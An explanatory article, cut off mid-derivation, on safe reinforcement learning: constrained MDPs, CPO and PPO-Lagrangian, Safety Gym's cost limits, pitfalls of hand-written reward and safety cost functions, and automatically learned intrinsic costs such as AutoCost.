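# Learning safety cost functions automatically in reinforcement learning

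## What is a safety cost, and what makes one intrinsic?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures progress on its task. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the safety cost, which marks events the agent must avoid, such as a collision or entry into a forbidden area. Researchers usually write this cost by hand, and agents trained on it often still cause those events. One remedy is to keep the handwritten cost and search for another cost to add to it during training. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) claims to be the first work to automate that search with the aim of eliminating violations.

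### The constrained problem

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, $J_r(\pi)$.

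The constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, adds a cost $c_t$ at each step and a cost limit $d$. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

The expectation is an average over runs, since both the policy and the environment can be random. A policy that meets the limit is feasible, and the agent should find the feasible policy with the most reward. The framework allows several costs, each with its own limit, but experiments often combine them into one and sum it without discounting over a fixed-length episode.

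A limit on a sum suits some dangers better than others. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it is natural for quantities such as fuel or total exposure, where only the total matters, and less natural for quantities that must stay within a limit at every step, such as the torque on a joint. It is also an awkward fit for collisions, because a designer who wants none is not really setting a budget, yet most algorithms used for this problem expect one.

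### Why the cost stays apart from the reward

A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward instead of using a separate cost, but the right size for the penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a set of test tasks, describes a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

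The workable range of penalties can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a region smaller than the circle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot's safety cost was very high, while with a coefficient of 5 the robot kept the cost down but never learned to earn any reward.

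Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue more generally that a designer has no way to translate a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training. A fixed penalty also does nothing to keep the agent within its limit while it is still learning. They also conjecture that costs are easier to reuse than rewards. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a cost for striking a human applies to both jobs.

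The same paper reports an objection to the whole approach. Someone still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one yields an unsafe agent, so constraints may only move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another. Ray and co-authors reply that techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. That is true, but it concedes that constraints don't solve the specification problem by themselves. With constraints, the designer doesn't have to guess how much reward should offset a given harm, but what counts as harm still has to be specified or learned.

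### How a learner uses the cost

An agent pays a cost when the violation happens, while the action that made it unavoidable may lie many steps earlier. A cost critic bridges the gap. It is a learned estimate, usually a neural network, of

$$Q_c^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big],$$

the total cost that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts on its policy. Training nudges each estimate towards the cost that the agent has just received plus the discounted estimate for what comes next, so a warning spreads backwards from the violation to the states that lead to it. Many algorithms learn the estimate for states alone and derive from it a cost advantage, $A_c(s,a)$: how much more cost an action brings than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Either way the critic can only learn from the costs that the agent receives,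 which is why the shape of the cost function matters so much for training.

PPO-Lagrangian puts an adaptive price on cost. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small, clipped steps, and it solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, calls the multiplier $\lambda$ "a learned price of constraint violation". After each batch of experience, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the excess of cost over the limit, or lowers it in proportion to the shortfall, but never below zero. Suppose the limit is 25 and $\lambda$ moves by 0.05 per unit of difference. If episodes average a cost of 40, $\lambda$ rises by 0.75. If the average later falls to 20, $\lambda$ falls by 0.25. In the related algorithms that *SGPC* (2026) describes,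 a reward critic and a cost critic train side by side and the policy minimises $-Q_r + \lambda Q_c$, so $\lambda$ is the weight on the cost critic.

The scheme's weakness is that $\lambda$ takes time to adjust. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that the agent may break the constraint while $\lambda$ is too small, and may learn too slowly if $\lambda$ starts too large. Achiam and his co-authors saw both problems with an algorithm closely related to PPO-Lagrangian. Their four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run, and the cost then spiked because $\lambda$ could not rise fast enough. In simpler tasks they started $\lambda$ at 1,000, which kept the agent within the limit but could substantially reduce its reward.

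Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the algorithm that the 2017 paper introduced, has no price that drifts from one update to the next. It asks at every update which nearby policy earns the most reward while its predicted cost stays within the limit:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d, \quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

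Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $A_r$ is the reward counterpart of $A_c$. The last condition defines the trust region by limiting the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies' action probabilities to a small amount $\delta$. Inside that region, data from the old policy still predict the new policy's cost fairly well. The practical algorithm solves a simplified version of the problem and shortens the step if the estimated cost is too high. When no step in the region meets the cost limit, the algorithm takes the step that lowers cost fastest, regardless of reward.

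CPO guarantees that the new policy's cost exceeds the limit by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. This bound is loose, at about 1,400 times $\epsilon$ with the settings that He and colleagues use ($\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$). It also applies only to the exact update, which the practical algorithm approximates.

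Results are mixed on which method stays within its cost limit better. The 2017 experiments favoured CPO over an adaptive penalty, but Ray, Achiam and colleagues later found the reverse on eighteen harder tasks. On a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1, CPO had a return of 0.784 and an excess over the cost limit of 0.593, against 0.24 and 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian. They attribute CPO's overshoot to approximation errors. They also left out an extra learned cost that the 2017 paper had used with CPO, but CPO had come close to its limit without it in the 2017 tasks, so the omission probably explains only part of the reversal.

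### Safety Gym and the budget of 25

Those eighteen tasks belong to Safety Gym, a family of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. Most work on learned costs uses either Safety Gym or its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. In the Goal task, a robot must reach a marked circle on the floor, and a new circle appears elsewhere each time it succeeds. In Push, it must push a box into the circle. Hazards are also circles on the floor. The robot can drive across them, but it incurs a cost for as long as it is inside one. Pillars are rigid obstacles that it must not touch. Other tasks and obstacles include buttons to press, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins.

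The suite comes with three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels and must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and must learn to walk before it can learn to move safely. All three sense their surroundings through simulated lidar, in which each sensor registers one kind of object. The layout changes randomly every episode, so memorising a route is useless.

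The benchmark's default reward includes hand-crafted guidance, giving the robot a little reward for each bit of progress towards the goal. The default cost has no such guidance and is simply 1 on a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 on every other step.

Safety Gym leaves the cost limit to the user. In their experiments, Ray et al. set it to 25 over episodes of 1,000 steps, which allows an unsafe interaction on 2.5% of steps. Tomilin, Boustani et al. (2026) still call a policy safe when its average episode cost stays below 25 in *CRAX*, a faster benchmark modelled partly on Safety-Gymnasium. A robot reported as safe in a published table can therefore cross a hazard in every episode. He et al. instead set the limit to zero.

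### What a limit of zero means

An average limit also permits uneven behaviour. A policy that drives without violations in nine episodes out of ten and commits 250 in the tenth averages 25 per episode, so it meets a limit of 25. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter version that requires the total to stay under the limit with probability one, and this policy would fail it.

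At a limit of zero the difference disappears, provided that costs are never negative and $\gamma$ is above zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ c_t \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \sum_t \gamma^t c_t = 0 \ \text{ with probability one}$$

$$\Rightarrow\; c_t = 0 \ \text{ at every step, with probability one.}$$

A cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is essentially always zero. A policy that meets a zero limit in expectation is therefore also safe at every step, which is why He and colleagues see the zero limit as connecting safety in expectation with safety at every step. The result applies only to the trajectories the policy itself produces from the task's starting conditions, not to states it never reaches. Setting an algorithm's limit to zero also doesn't guarantee that it will find such a policy, and in practice standard learners fall short.

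Without the condition on negative costs, the total cost can be zero even when the robot has hit an obstacle. He et al. tried a cost equal to how much closer the robot had moved to the nearest obstacle since the previous step. Retreating then produced a negative cost, which could cancel the positive cost of an earlier approach. Neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations with this cost.

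Negative costs can also be deliberate. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to an unsafe step and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to a safe one, over $T+1$ steps, where $\delta$ now stands for a tolerated probability of failure. Without discounting, an expected total cost of at most zero means that the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, so the chance of any unsafe step is also at most $\delta$. The reverse does not hold, because a policy that rarely fails may take many unsafe steps when it does. In a special case, the cost limit is itself a probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) shows that if the agent can never leave the unsafe condition and incurs a cost of 1 only once, on entering it, the expected discounted cost equals a time-discounted probability of having become unsafe.

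### Extrinsic and intrinsic costs

The extrinsic cost comes with the task and defines what counts as a violation. "Zero violation" always refers to this cost. An intrinsic cost is an extra cost, learned or computed, that is used alongside the extrinsic cost to guide training.

Costs also differ in shape. An indicator cost is 1 on a violation and 0 otherwise. A graded cost measures how bad a violation is and is 0 otherwise. A dense cost is also nonzero near a violation, so the agent gets a signal before it commits one. He and colleagues use a graded cost for hazards, equal to the robot's depth inside the circle, and an indicator cost for pillars. The table uses an invented hazard of radius 0.2, with a dense cost that starts 0.4 from its centre and rises linearly towards it.

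| Distance from centre | Indicator cost | Depth inside hazard | Dense cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.19 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Only the dense cost distinguishes a robot at 0.30, about to enter, from one at a comfortable distance. That would also make it a poor definition of a violation, because a robot at 0.30 has not committed one.

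In AutoCost the intrinsic cost is added to the extrinsic cost, and the learner trains on the sum:

$$c^{ex+in}_\theta(s) = c^{ex}(s) + c^{in}_\theta(s), \qquad c^{in}_\theta(s) \ge 0,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the numbers that the search adjusts. Because the added term is never negative, the sum is never smaller than the extrinsic cost, and any policy that keeps the sum within the limit keeps the extrinsic cost within it as well. The addition can tighten the constraint and cannot loosen it. What it can do is exclude policies that were safe and earned more reward, or, if it charges something everywhere, leave no policy that meets a zero limit at all.

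Adding such a term to the cost predates AutoCost. Achiam and colleagues used a model, retrained at every update, to predict the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and added that probability to their indicator cost. They did this for a margin of safety and noted that it also smoothed out a sparse signal. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) uses "intrinsic cost" to mean something different, a term that draws on the agent's memory to correct a cost critic whose estimates are too low. Its weight rises when the critic underestimates and falls when the critic overestimates. AutoCost differs in that it judges an intrinsic cost by training policies with it and measuring how much extrinsic cost they still incur.

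When the cost function is learned, designers don't have to decide how far from a hazard the cost should begin or how steeply it should rise. They still have to supply the test for a violation, and any harm the test leaves out does not affect how the search compares candidate cost functions.

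## Why are safety costs hard to write by hand?

A safety cost has to define which events count as violations and give the agent a signal from which it can learn to avoid them. An indicator cost defines violations exactly, but it is zero until one occurs, so the agent gets no warning. A dense cost provides that warning but is a poor definition of a violation.

In a simulator, most of the work of identifying hazards is already done, because whoever built the task also defined them. On a real road, identifying them may be the harder part of writing a safety cost.

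### What driving rewards get wrong

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 publications that train driving agents by reinforcement learning. They studied ten of these closely, mostly by writing to the authors, and devised eight sanity checks that apply to cost functions as well as rewards. Five look for definite faults: advice on how to drive mixed in with the measure of outcomes, rankings that contradict human consensus, excessive risk tolerance, loopholes, and missing considerations. The other three look for warning signs: double counting, trial-and-error tuning, and an incomplete description of the problem.

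Two of the checks test how heavily the reward functions penalize a collision. One compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The totals could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the car that crashed a higher total reward than the parked car.

The other check asks how much risk a reward function accepts. Suppose that a completed trip of length $L$ earns 1, spread evenly along the route, that a parked car earns 0, and that a collision costs $C$. A crash halfway then totals $0.5 - C$. If a fraction $p$ of trips succeed and the rest end in a halfway crash, driving and parking earn the same when

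$$p + (1-p)(0.5 - C) = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{p}{1-p} = C - 0.5.$$

Suppose a self-driving car earns reward in proportion to the distance it drives, and each collision carries a penalty equal to the reward for $C$ trips of length $L$. The car earns the same total reward as a parked car if it drives an average of $C \times L$ per collision. With a penalty worth ten trips and trips of 10 km, that distance is 100 km. If crashes happen halfway through a trip on average and $C$ is below 0.5, even a car that crashes on every trip earns more than a parked one.

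Knox and colleagues did the same calculation for the nine published functions and compared the results with American accident statistics. Even under the strictest function, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still be acceptable. The estimate is rough, and one of the functions was written for a racing game, but the gap is so large that the comparison would hold even if the estimate were far off.

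A low collision penalty may well help an agent learn, but it misstates how bad a collision is. With a high penalty, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn not to move at all, and then it never gets the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues accept that this is a problem but reject a low penalty as the solution. They suggest starting from a better policy, or gradually raising the collision weight to its true value during training, as a temporary aid that the designer keeps separate from the true reward.

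With a cost limit, the designer doesn't have to decide how many trips a collision is worth, but the limit still doesn't account for harms the designer left out. By the reviewers' count, which they acknowledge is subjective, all ten functions omitted at least one relevant consideration from a list that included traffic law, passenger experience and effects on people outside the car.

At least 13 of the 19 publications included advice on how to drive, in the form of rewards or penalties that encourage behaviour usually associated with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Eight of these 13 publications were among the ten that the reviewers studied closely, and none of the eight explicitly separated the advice from the measure of outcomes.

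The reviewers also asked how researchers had designed their reward functions, and all eight author groups that answered had adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the trained agent behaved acceptably. Only one of the ten papers gave its full reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time-step length, so the other nine did not include enough detail for a reader to reconstruct the problem.

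### Experts and a very small task

Driving is complicated enough that anyone might leave something out of a hand-written cost. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses a much simpler task. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function for this task is just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

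Thirty people each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for finishing in the top ten. All had experience with reinforcement learning, though for some that meant a course, and seven were undergraduates. To test whether each submitted reward encoded the task, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under that reward and compared its score with that of the best policy under the true measure. They found that 83% of the submissions encoded the task when food and water were in adjacent corners, and 47% did when the corners were opposite.

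The most common cause was that participants graded each situation by how good it seemed. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that quenching thirst mattered more than eating. Each number looks sensible alone, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over the episode. Its best policy was therefore to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 per step, up to 60 in total. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate.

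Costs add up across steps. Under the depth cost that He et al. use for hazards, one step at a depth of 0.15 costs as much as fifteen steps at 0.01, even if the designer considers one worse than the other. A limit of zero forbids both, but any looser limit lets the agent trade one for the other.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

The participants often wrote rewards that worked in the layouts they had probably pictured but failed in others. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, starts from that pattern. As Booth and colleagues describe it, the approach treats a written reward function as evidence about the designer's true goal. It tries to infer that goal by working out which goals would have led a sensible designer to write the function for the environments they had in mind.

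Suppose a designer writes a cost function for a floor robot and tests it only in rooms without stairs, and the function assigns zero cost to the top of a staircase. An ordinary learner treats the stairs as safe. Inverse reward design treats that zero as almost no evidence, because the designer would have written the same function for rooms without stairs whether or not they cared about falls. A cautious agent would therefore avoid the stairs. But it still doesn't know whether they are dangerous, and if it avoids everything its designer never considered, it may get little done. Methods that infer costs from human data are one way to supply the missing information.

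A designer can also test a function before trusting it. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues proposed in 2025, extends the idea behind Knox's parked-car check. A person ranks a set of trajectories from best to worst, the candidate reward function ranks the same set by return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. The coefficient is 1 when the rankings match, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The person only needs opinions about which behaviour is better, not a correct reward function to compare against. The test should catch a reward function that scores a crash above a parked car, provided the set includes both.

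If no trajectory in the set goes near a staircase, a high coefficient is not evidence that the cost function handles stairs correctly. Agreement also doesn't ensure that the cost function helps a learner avoid violations. A sum of indicator costs can rank safe runs above unsafe ones perfectly and still give the learner no warning before a violation.

### A signal can suit one learner and fail another

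Booth and colleagues tested whether a signal that is good for one learner is good for others, using 5,196 reward functions for the same food-and-water task. They trained agents on each function with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state, and ranked the functions by the true score the agents accumulated during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the functions again.

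The rankings barely agreed when the discount factor or the learning rate changed, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. One function did badly with a discount factor of 0.99 and well with 0.8. Over 1,000 further runs of each, its average scores were still roughly 5,000 to 20,000 with 0.99 and 87,000 to 102,000 with 0.8. Some of the disagreement across functions could still be noise, since most had only ten runs per setting. The set also included functions that did not encode the task.

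A smaller comparison avoids part of that second problem because it used 107 participant-written functions that did encode the task in its easy layouts. Across four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. A function could therefore describe the goal acceptably and train one algorithm well but be of little use to another.

People tuning rewards by hand had the same problem. Booth and colleagues studied the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. The researchers retrained three standard algorithms on every reward each person had tried. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward did much better than the final choice on at least one algorithm. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

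The evidence comes from one small gridworld and concerns rewards rather than costs. Still, designing rewards by trial and error is widespread. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had done so for their latest reward function. A cost tuned by hand against one constrained learner could fail in the same way, and an automated search that uses only one learner could repeat the failure faster.

### How large should a penalty be?

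Even a designer who knows which states are unsafe must still choose a penalty for entering them. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a chain of four states. The agent starts one step from an unsafe state and, in the other direction, two steps from the goal. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the run ends at either the goal or the unsafe state. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also 1, the agent's best plan is to go straight there, for a total of −1 against −2 for reaching the goal. The safe route becomes the better plan only when the unsafe state's penalty exceeds 2.

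Making the penalty enormous is no free solution. In a gridworld with a patch of lava, the same researchers tried penalties from 0 to 5. Small ones left the agent falling into the lava, while large ones made it take longer to settle on a policy. They therefore looked for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as the environment allows, and proposed

$$\bar R = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}.$$

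Here $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. $C$ (not the collision penalty above) measures how far the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is 1 in a deterministic task and 0 when choices make no difference. The product $(R_{\min} - R_{\max})D$ bounds what an agent could gain by ending a run in the wrong place. Dividing by $C$ accounts for chance, because if the safer choice lowers the probability of disaster by only 0.1, the penalty must be ten times as large to have the same effect on the expected return. In the deterministic chain, $D = 2$ and $C = 1$, which gives −2, the threshold found above.

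Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any penalty harsher than the one the formula gives makes the optimal policy as safe as possible. They also claim that any milder penalty makes it unsafe, but this looks too strong. In a version of their own chain where the outcome of an action is almost random, a milder penalty based on $C$ alone also produced safe policies. The formula is therefore better read as giving a penalty that is large enough, but not necessarily the smallest one that works.

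An agent usually doesn't know $D$ or $C$, so the practical algorithm estimates the penalty from experience. It tracks the lowest and highest values the agent has assigned to any state and uses the gap between them as the penalty. Accidents lower the agent's estimates and widen the gap, so the penalty grows in more random environments. In tests on a version of Safety Gym's Goal task where touching a hazard ended the episode, the agent failed far less often than CPO and a Lagrangian method, both with a cost limit of zero, but it also earned less reward.

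This automates only the size of the penalty. The designer still has to list the unsafe states, and the theory covers only states that end the run, so it leaves out a robot that crosses a hazard and carries on. Every unsafe state also gets the same penalty, so in their example, breaking a vase counts the same as hitting a baby. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that applies the gap to unsafe transitions and adds no settings for a designer to tune.

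Many researchers still set the size of the violation penalty by hand. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a penalty that varies by environment. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses penalties of 1 and 1,000 for its comparison agents.

### Three distance costs on one path

The obvious way to warn a robot about a hazard is to charge it for getting closer. He and colleagues tried three such costs by hand before turning to automated search. With $d_t$ for the robot's distance from the nearest hazard at step $t$, they are

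$$\text{clipped: } \max(d_{t-1} - d_t,\, 0), \qquad \text{signed: } d_{t-1} - d_t, \qquad \text{indicator: } \mathbb{1}[d_{t-1} - d_t \ge 0].$$

The table applies them to an invented path past a single hazard of radius 0.2, with distances measured from the hazard's centre. The robot never enters the hazard, so the extrinsic cost is zero throughout.

| Step | Distance | Clipped | Signed | Indicator |
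|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **0.30** | **−0.10** | **3** |

Under the clipped cost, this safe drive exceeds a cost limit of zero. So does any drive that ever reduces the distance to the nearest hazard, however far away the hazard is, because reducing the distance from 3.0 to 2.7 adds the same cost as reducing it from 0.6 to 0.3. A robot that strictly obeyed the limit could hardly travel to a goal among scattered hazards.

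CPO quickly reached zero violations, but its reward suffered. PPO-Lagrangian ended close to zero violations with a reward that He and colleagues considered satisfactory. They attribute the difference to the algorithms' designs but do not elaborate. It probably arises because CPO ignores reward when it cannot find a nearby policy within the cost limit, whereas PPO-Lagrangian keeps weighing reward against cost.

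The indicator version is even harsher because it assigns a cost of 1 to any approach, however small. He and colleagues describe it as a cost for getting closer, but their formula also penalizes a step that leaves the distance unchanged, as step 3 shows. Staying still therefore incurs a cost of 1 per step, compared with 0 under the clipped cost. CPO reached zero violations and PPO-Lagrangian came close, but the reward of both fell sharply.

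The signed cost fails in the opposite direction. Its terms cancel, and without discounting only the two ends of the path remain:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (d_{t-1} - d_t) = d_0 - d_T.$$

Suppose the robot instead cuts through the hazard, at distances of 0.60, 0.30, 0.05, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.70. It is inside the circle at two of those points, but its total is again −0.10. With discounting at 0.99, the totals are about −0.09 for the safe path and −0.08 for the unsafe one. Both paths meet a limit of zero. The limit restricts little more than how far from the hazard the robot finishes compared with where it started, which explains why neither algorithm reached zero violations with this cost.

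The same cancellation is useful in a reward. The Goal task rewards progress in this signed form, so a robot that drives in circles earns no net reward. If the task rewarded each approach without penalizing each retreat, the robot could earn reward indefinitely by driving back and forth. A designer who reuses the signed form in a cost therefore creates a loophole with the same cancellation that prevents one in the reward.

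None of the three costs gave both algorithms zero violations and good reward. A designer could also widen each hazard by a hand-tuned safety margin, but would need to know the hazard's size and the robot's distance from it at every step.

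## Why do agents still break the rules when no cost is allowed?

Agents can still violate safety constraints when the cost limit is set to zero. He et al. trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym with limits of 0.5 and zero. The average extrinsic cost per episode fell to about 0.5 with the higher limit, but neither algorithm produced a violation-free policy with the limit at zero, even after training converged.

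He et al. considered whether the limit was not strict enough or the cost function was a poor training signal. They tested the first explanation by lowering the limit below zero and the second by trying hand-written costs based on distance.

### Limits below zero

No policy can meet a negative limit when costs are never negative, so such a limit only pushes the learner harder to reduce cost. CPO came close to zero violations at a limit of −0.1 and reached zero at −1.0, but it lost a large part of its reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

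The two update rules use the limit $d$ differently. CPO compares $d$ with the predicted cost of each possible step, which can be negative even though a real cost cannot. Suppose the current policy has a cost of 0.2 and the most cautious step in the trust region has a predicted cost of −0.2. At a limit of −0.1, that step passes, and CPO can still use part of the update to increase reward. At −1.0, no step passes, so CPO falls back on its cost-only step, at this update and the next. He and colleagues likewise explain the result by saying that CPO takes only the constraint into account when the limit is negative. The gap between predicted and real cost probably explains why −0.1 had a milder effect than −1.0.

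In PPO-Lagrangian's objective, the limit $d$ appears only in the term $\lambda d$. That term is the same for every policy, so the limit affects which policy scores best only through the updates to $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ changes by 0.05 per unit of excess cost and the average cost is 0.5, $\lambda$ rises per batch by 0.025 at a limit of zero, by 0.030 at −0.1 and by 0.075 at −1.0.

He et al. say that a negative limit leaves the penalty relatively unchanged. This is convincing for a limit of −0.1 but less so for −1.0, where $\lambda$ rises three times as fast and keeps rising even if the policy is perfectly safe. Agents may also still break the rules because $\lambda$ only multiplies the cost signal, which is zero or close to it when a batch contains no violations.

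When the limit $d$ is exactly zero, $J_c - d$ can never be negative, so the multiplier $\lambda$ can rise but never fall. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) points out that the result therefore depends heavily on the initial value of $\lambda$. If it starts low, the agent may keep violating the limit, and if it starts high, the agent may stay overcautious for the rest of training.

### Why a safe policy doesn't stay safe

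Suppose training reaches a policy with zero cost. Since cost can't be negative, this policy minimizes $J_c$, and the gradient there is zero. A small change in any direction then has no first-order effect on cost, so every step passes CPO's check and the whole update goes towards increasing reward. In a navigation task, that often means taking a shorter route that passes closer to a hazard.

If the step goes too far, violations return and the learner has to correct them. He et al. observed costs oscillating around the limit. Swings above and below a limit of 0.5 can cancel out, but costs can't fall below zero, so any oscillation at a limit of zero leaves a positive average. A limit of −1.0 would break this cycle for CPO by ruling out the updates that increase reward, which would explain both the safety and the lost reward.

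Indicator and depth costs make the problem worse because both are zero until the agent enters the hazard. Wagner and colleagues saw the consequences in a task where a car must drive in circles without leaving a marked area. Policies that had nearly eliminated violations sometimes started violating again for a while. They attribute this to an update rule that doesn't account for how far a safe policy is from an unsafe one.

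An agent that still breaks the rules can also, by chance, produce a batch with no violations. If a fraction $p$ of episodes contain a violation, a batch of $n$ independent episodes contains none with probability $(1-p)^n$. Wagner and colleagues collected 20,000 steps per update, or about 20 episodes of 1,000 steps.

| Episodes with a violation | Chance that a batch of 20 contains none |
|---|---|
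| 5% | 36% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

A policy that violates in 1% of episodes therefore shows no violations in about four batches out of five, and those batches give the learner no new evidence against a riskier route. As the violation rate falls, fewer batches contain a violation to correct. Reported results can also miss rare violations. Wagner and colleagues average their measurements over the last 50 episodes, and a policy with a 1% violation rate would show no violations in about 61% of such samples.

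### A cost critic that expects too little

Between violations, the learner relies on the cost critic's estimate of future costs. Gao and colleagues argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that this estimate tends to be too low.

Their argument starts with Q-learning applied to costs. When the agent is over its limit, the algorithm assumes that it will take the cheapest available action next, so it moves each estimate towards

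$$c + \gamma \min_{a'} Q_c(s', a').$$

Every estimate contains some error. Choosing the lowest one favours actions whose errors happen to be negative.

Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 1. The critic's error for each is either +0.5 or −0.5, independently and with equal probability.

| Estimate for action A | Estimate for action B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
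| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the expected minimum is $(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5)/4 = 0.75$. Each estimate is correct on average, but their minimum is on average 25% too low. The bias grows with more actions: with $n$ actions of this kind, the expected minimum is $0.5 + 2^{-n}$, or about 0.53 for five.

The general result needs only errors $\epsilon$ that average zero. The minimum can't exceed the estimate for any particular action $a$, so

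$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a'}\big(Q_c(s',a') + \epsilon_{a'}\big)\Big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s',a) + \epsilon_a\big] = Q_c(s',a).$$

If the cost estimates are correct on average, the lowest estimate is on average no higher than any action's true cost, and so no higher than the lowest true cost. The opposite problem is familiar with rewards, where choosing the highest of several noisy estimates leads the agent to overestimate future rewards.

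The error also spreads because each state's estimate depends on the next state's. Underestimating the cost by $b$ at every step could add up to an error of $b/(1-\gamma)$, or $100b$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. In practice the error may stay smaller, because when the agent takes an action whose cost is underestimated, it incurs the real cost and training raises the estimate.

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian don't take a minimum over actions. They adjust a policy in directions that the critic rates as less costly, and Gao and colleagues adapt an argument from TD3, a 2018 algorithm designed to reduce overestimated rewards. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy after a small step guided by the critic's estimate $\hat Q_c$, and $\pi$ the policy after a similar step guided by the true cost $Q_c$. On average over states,

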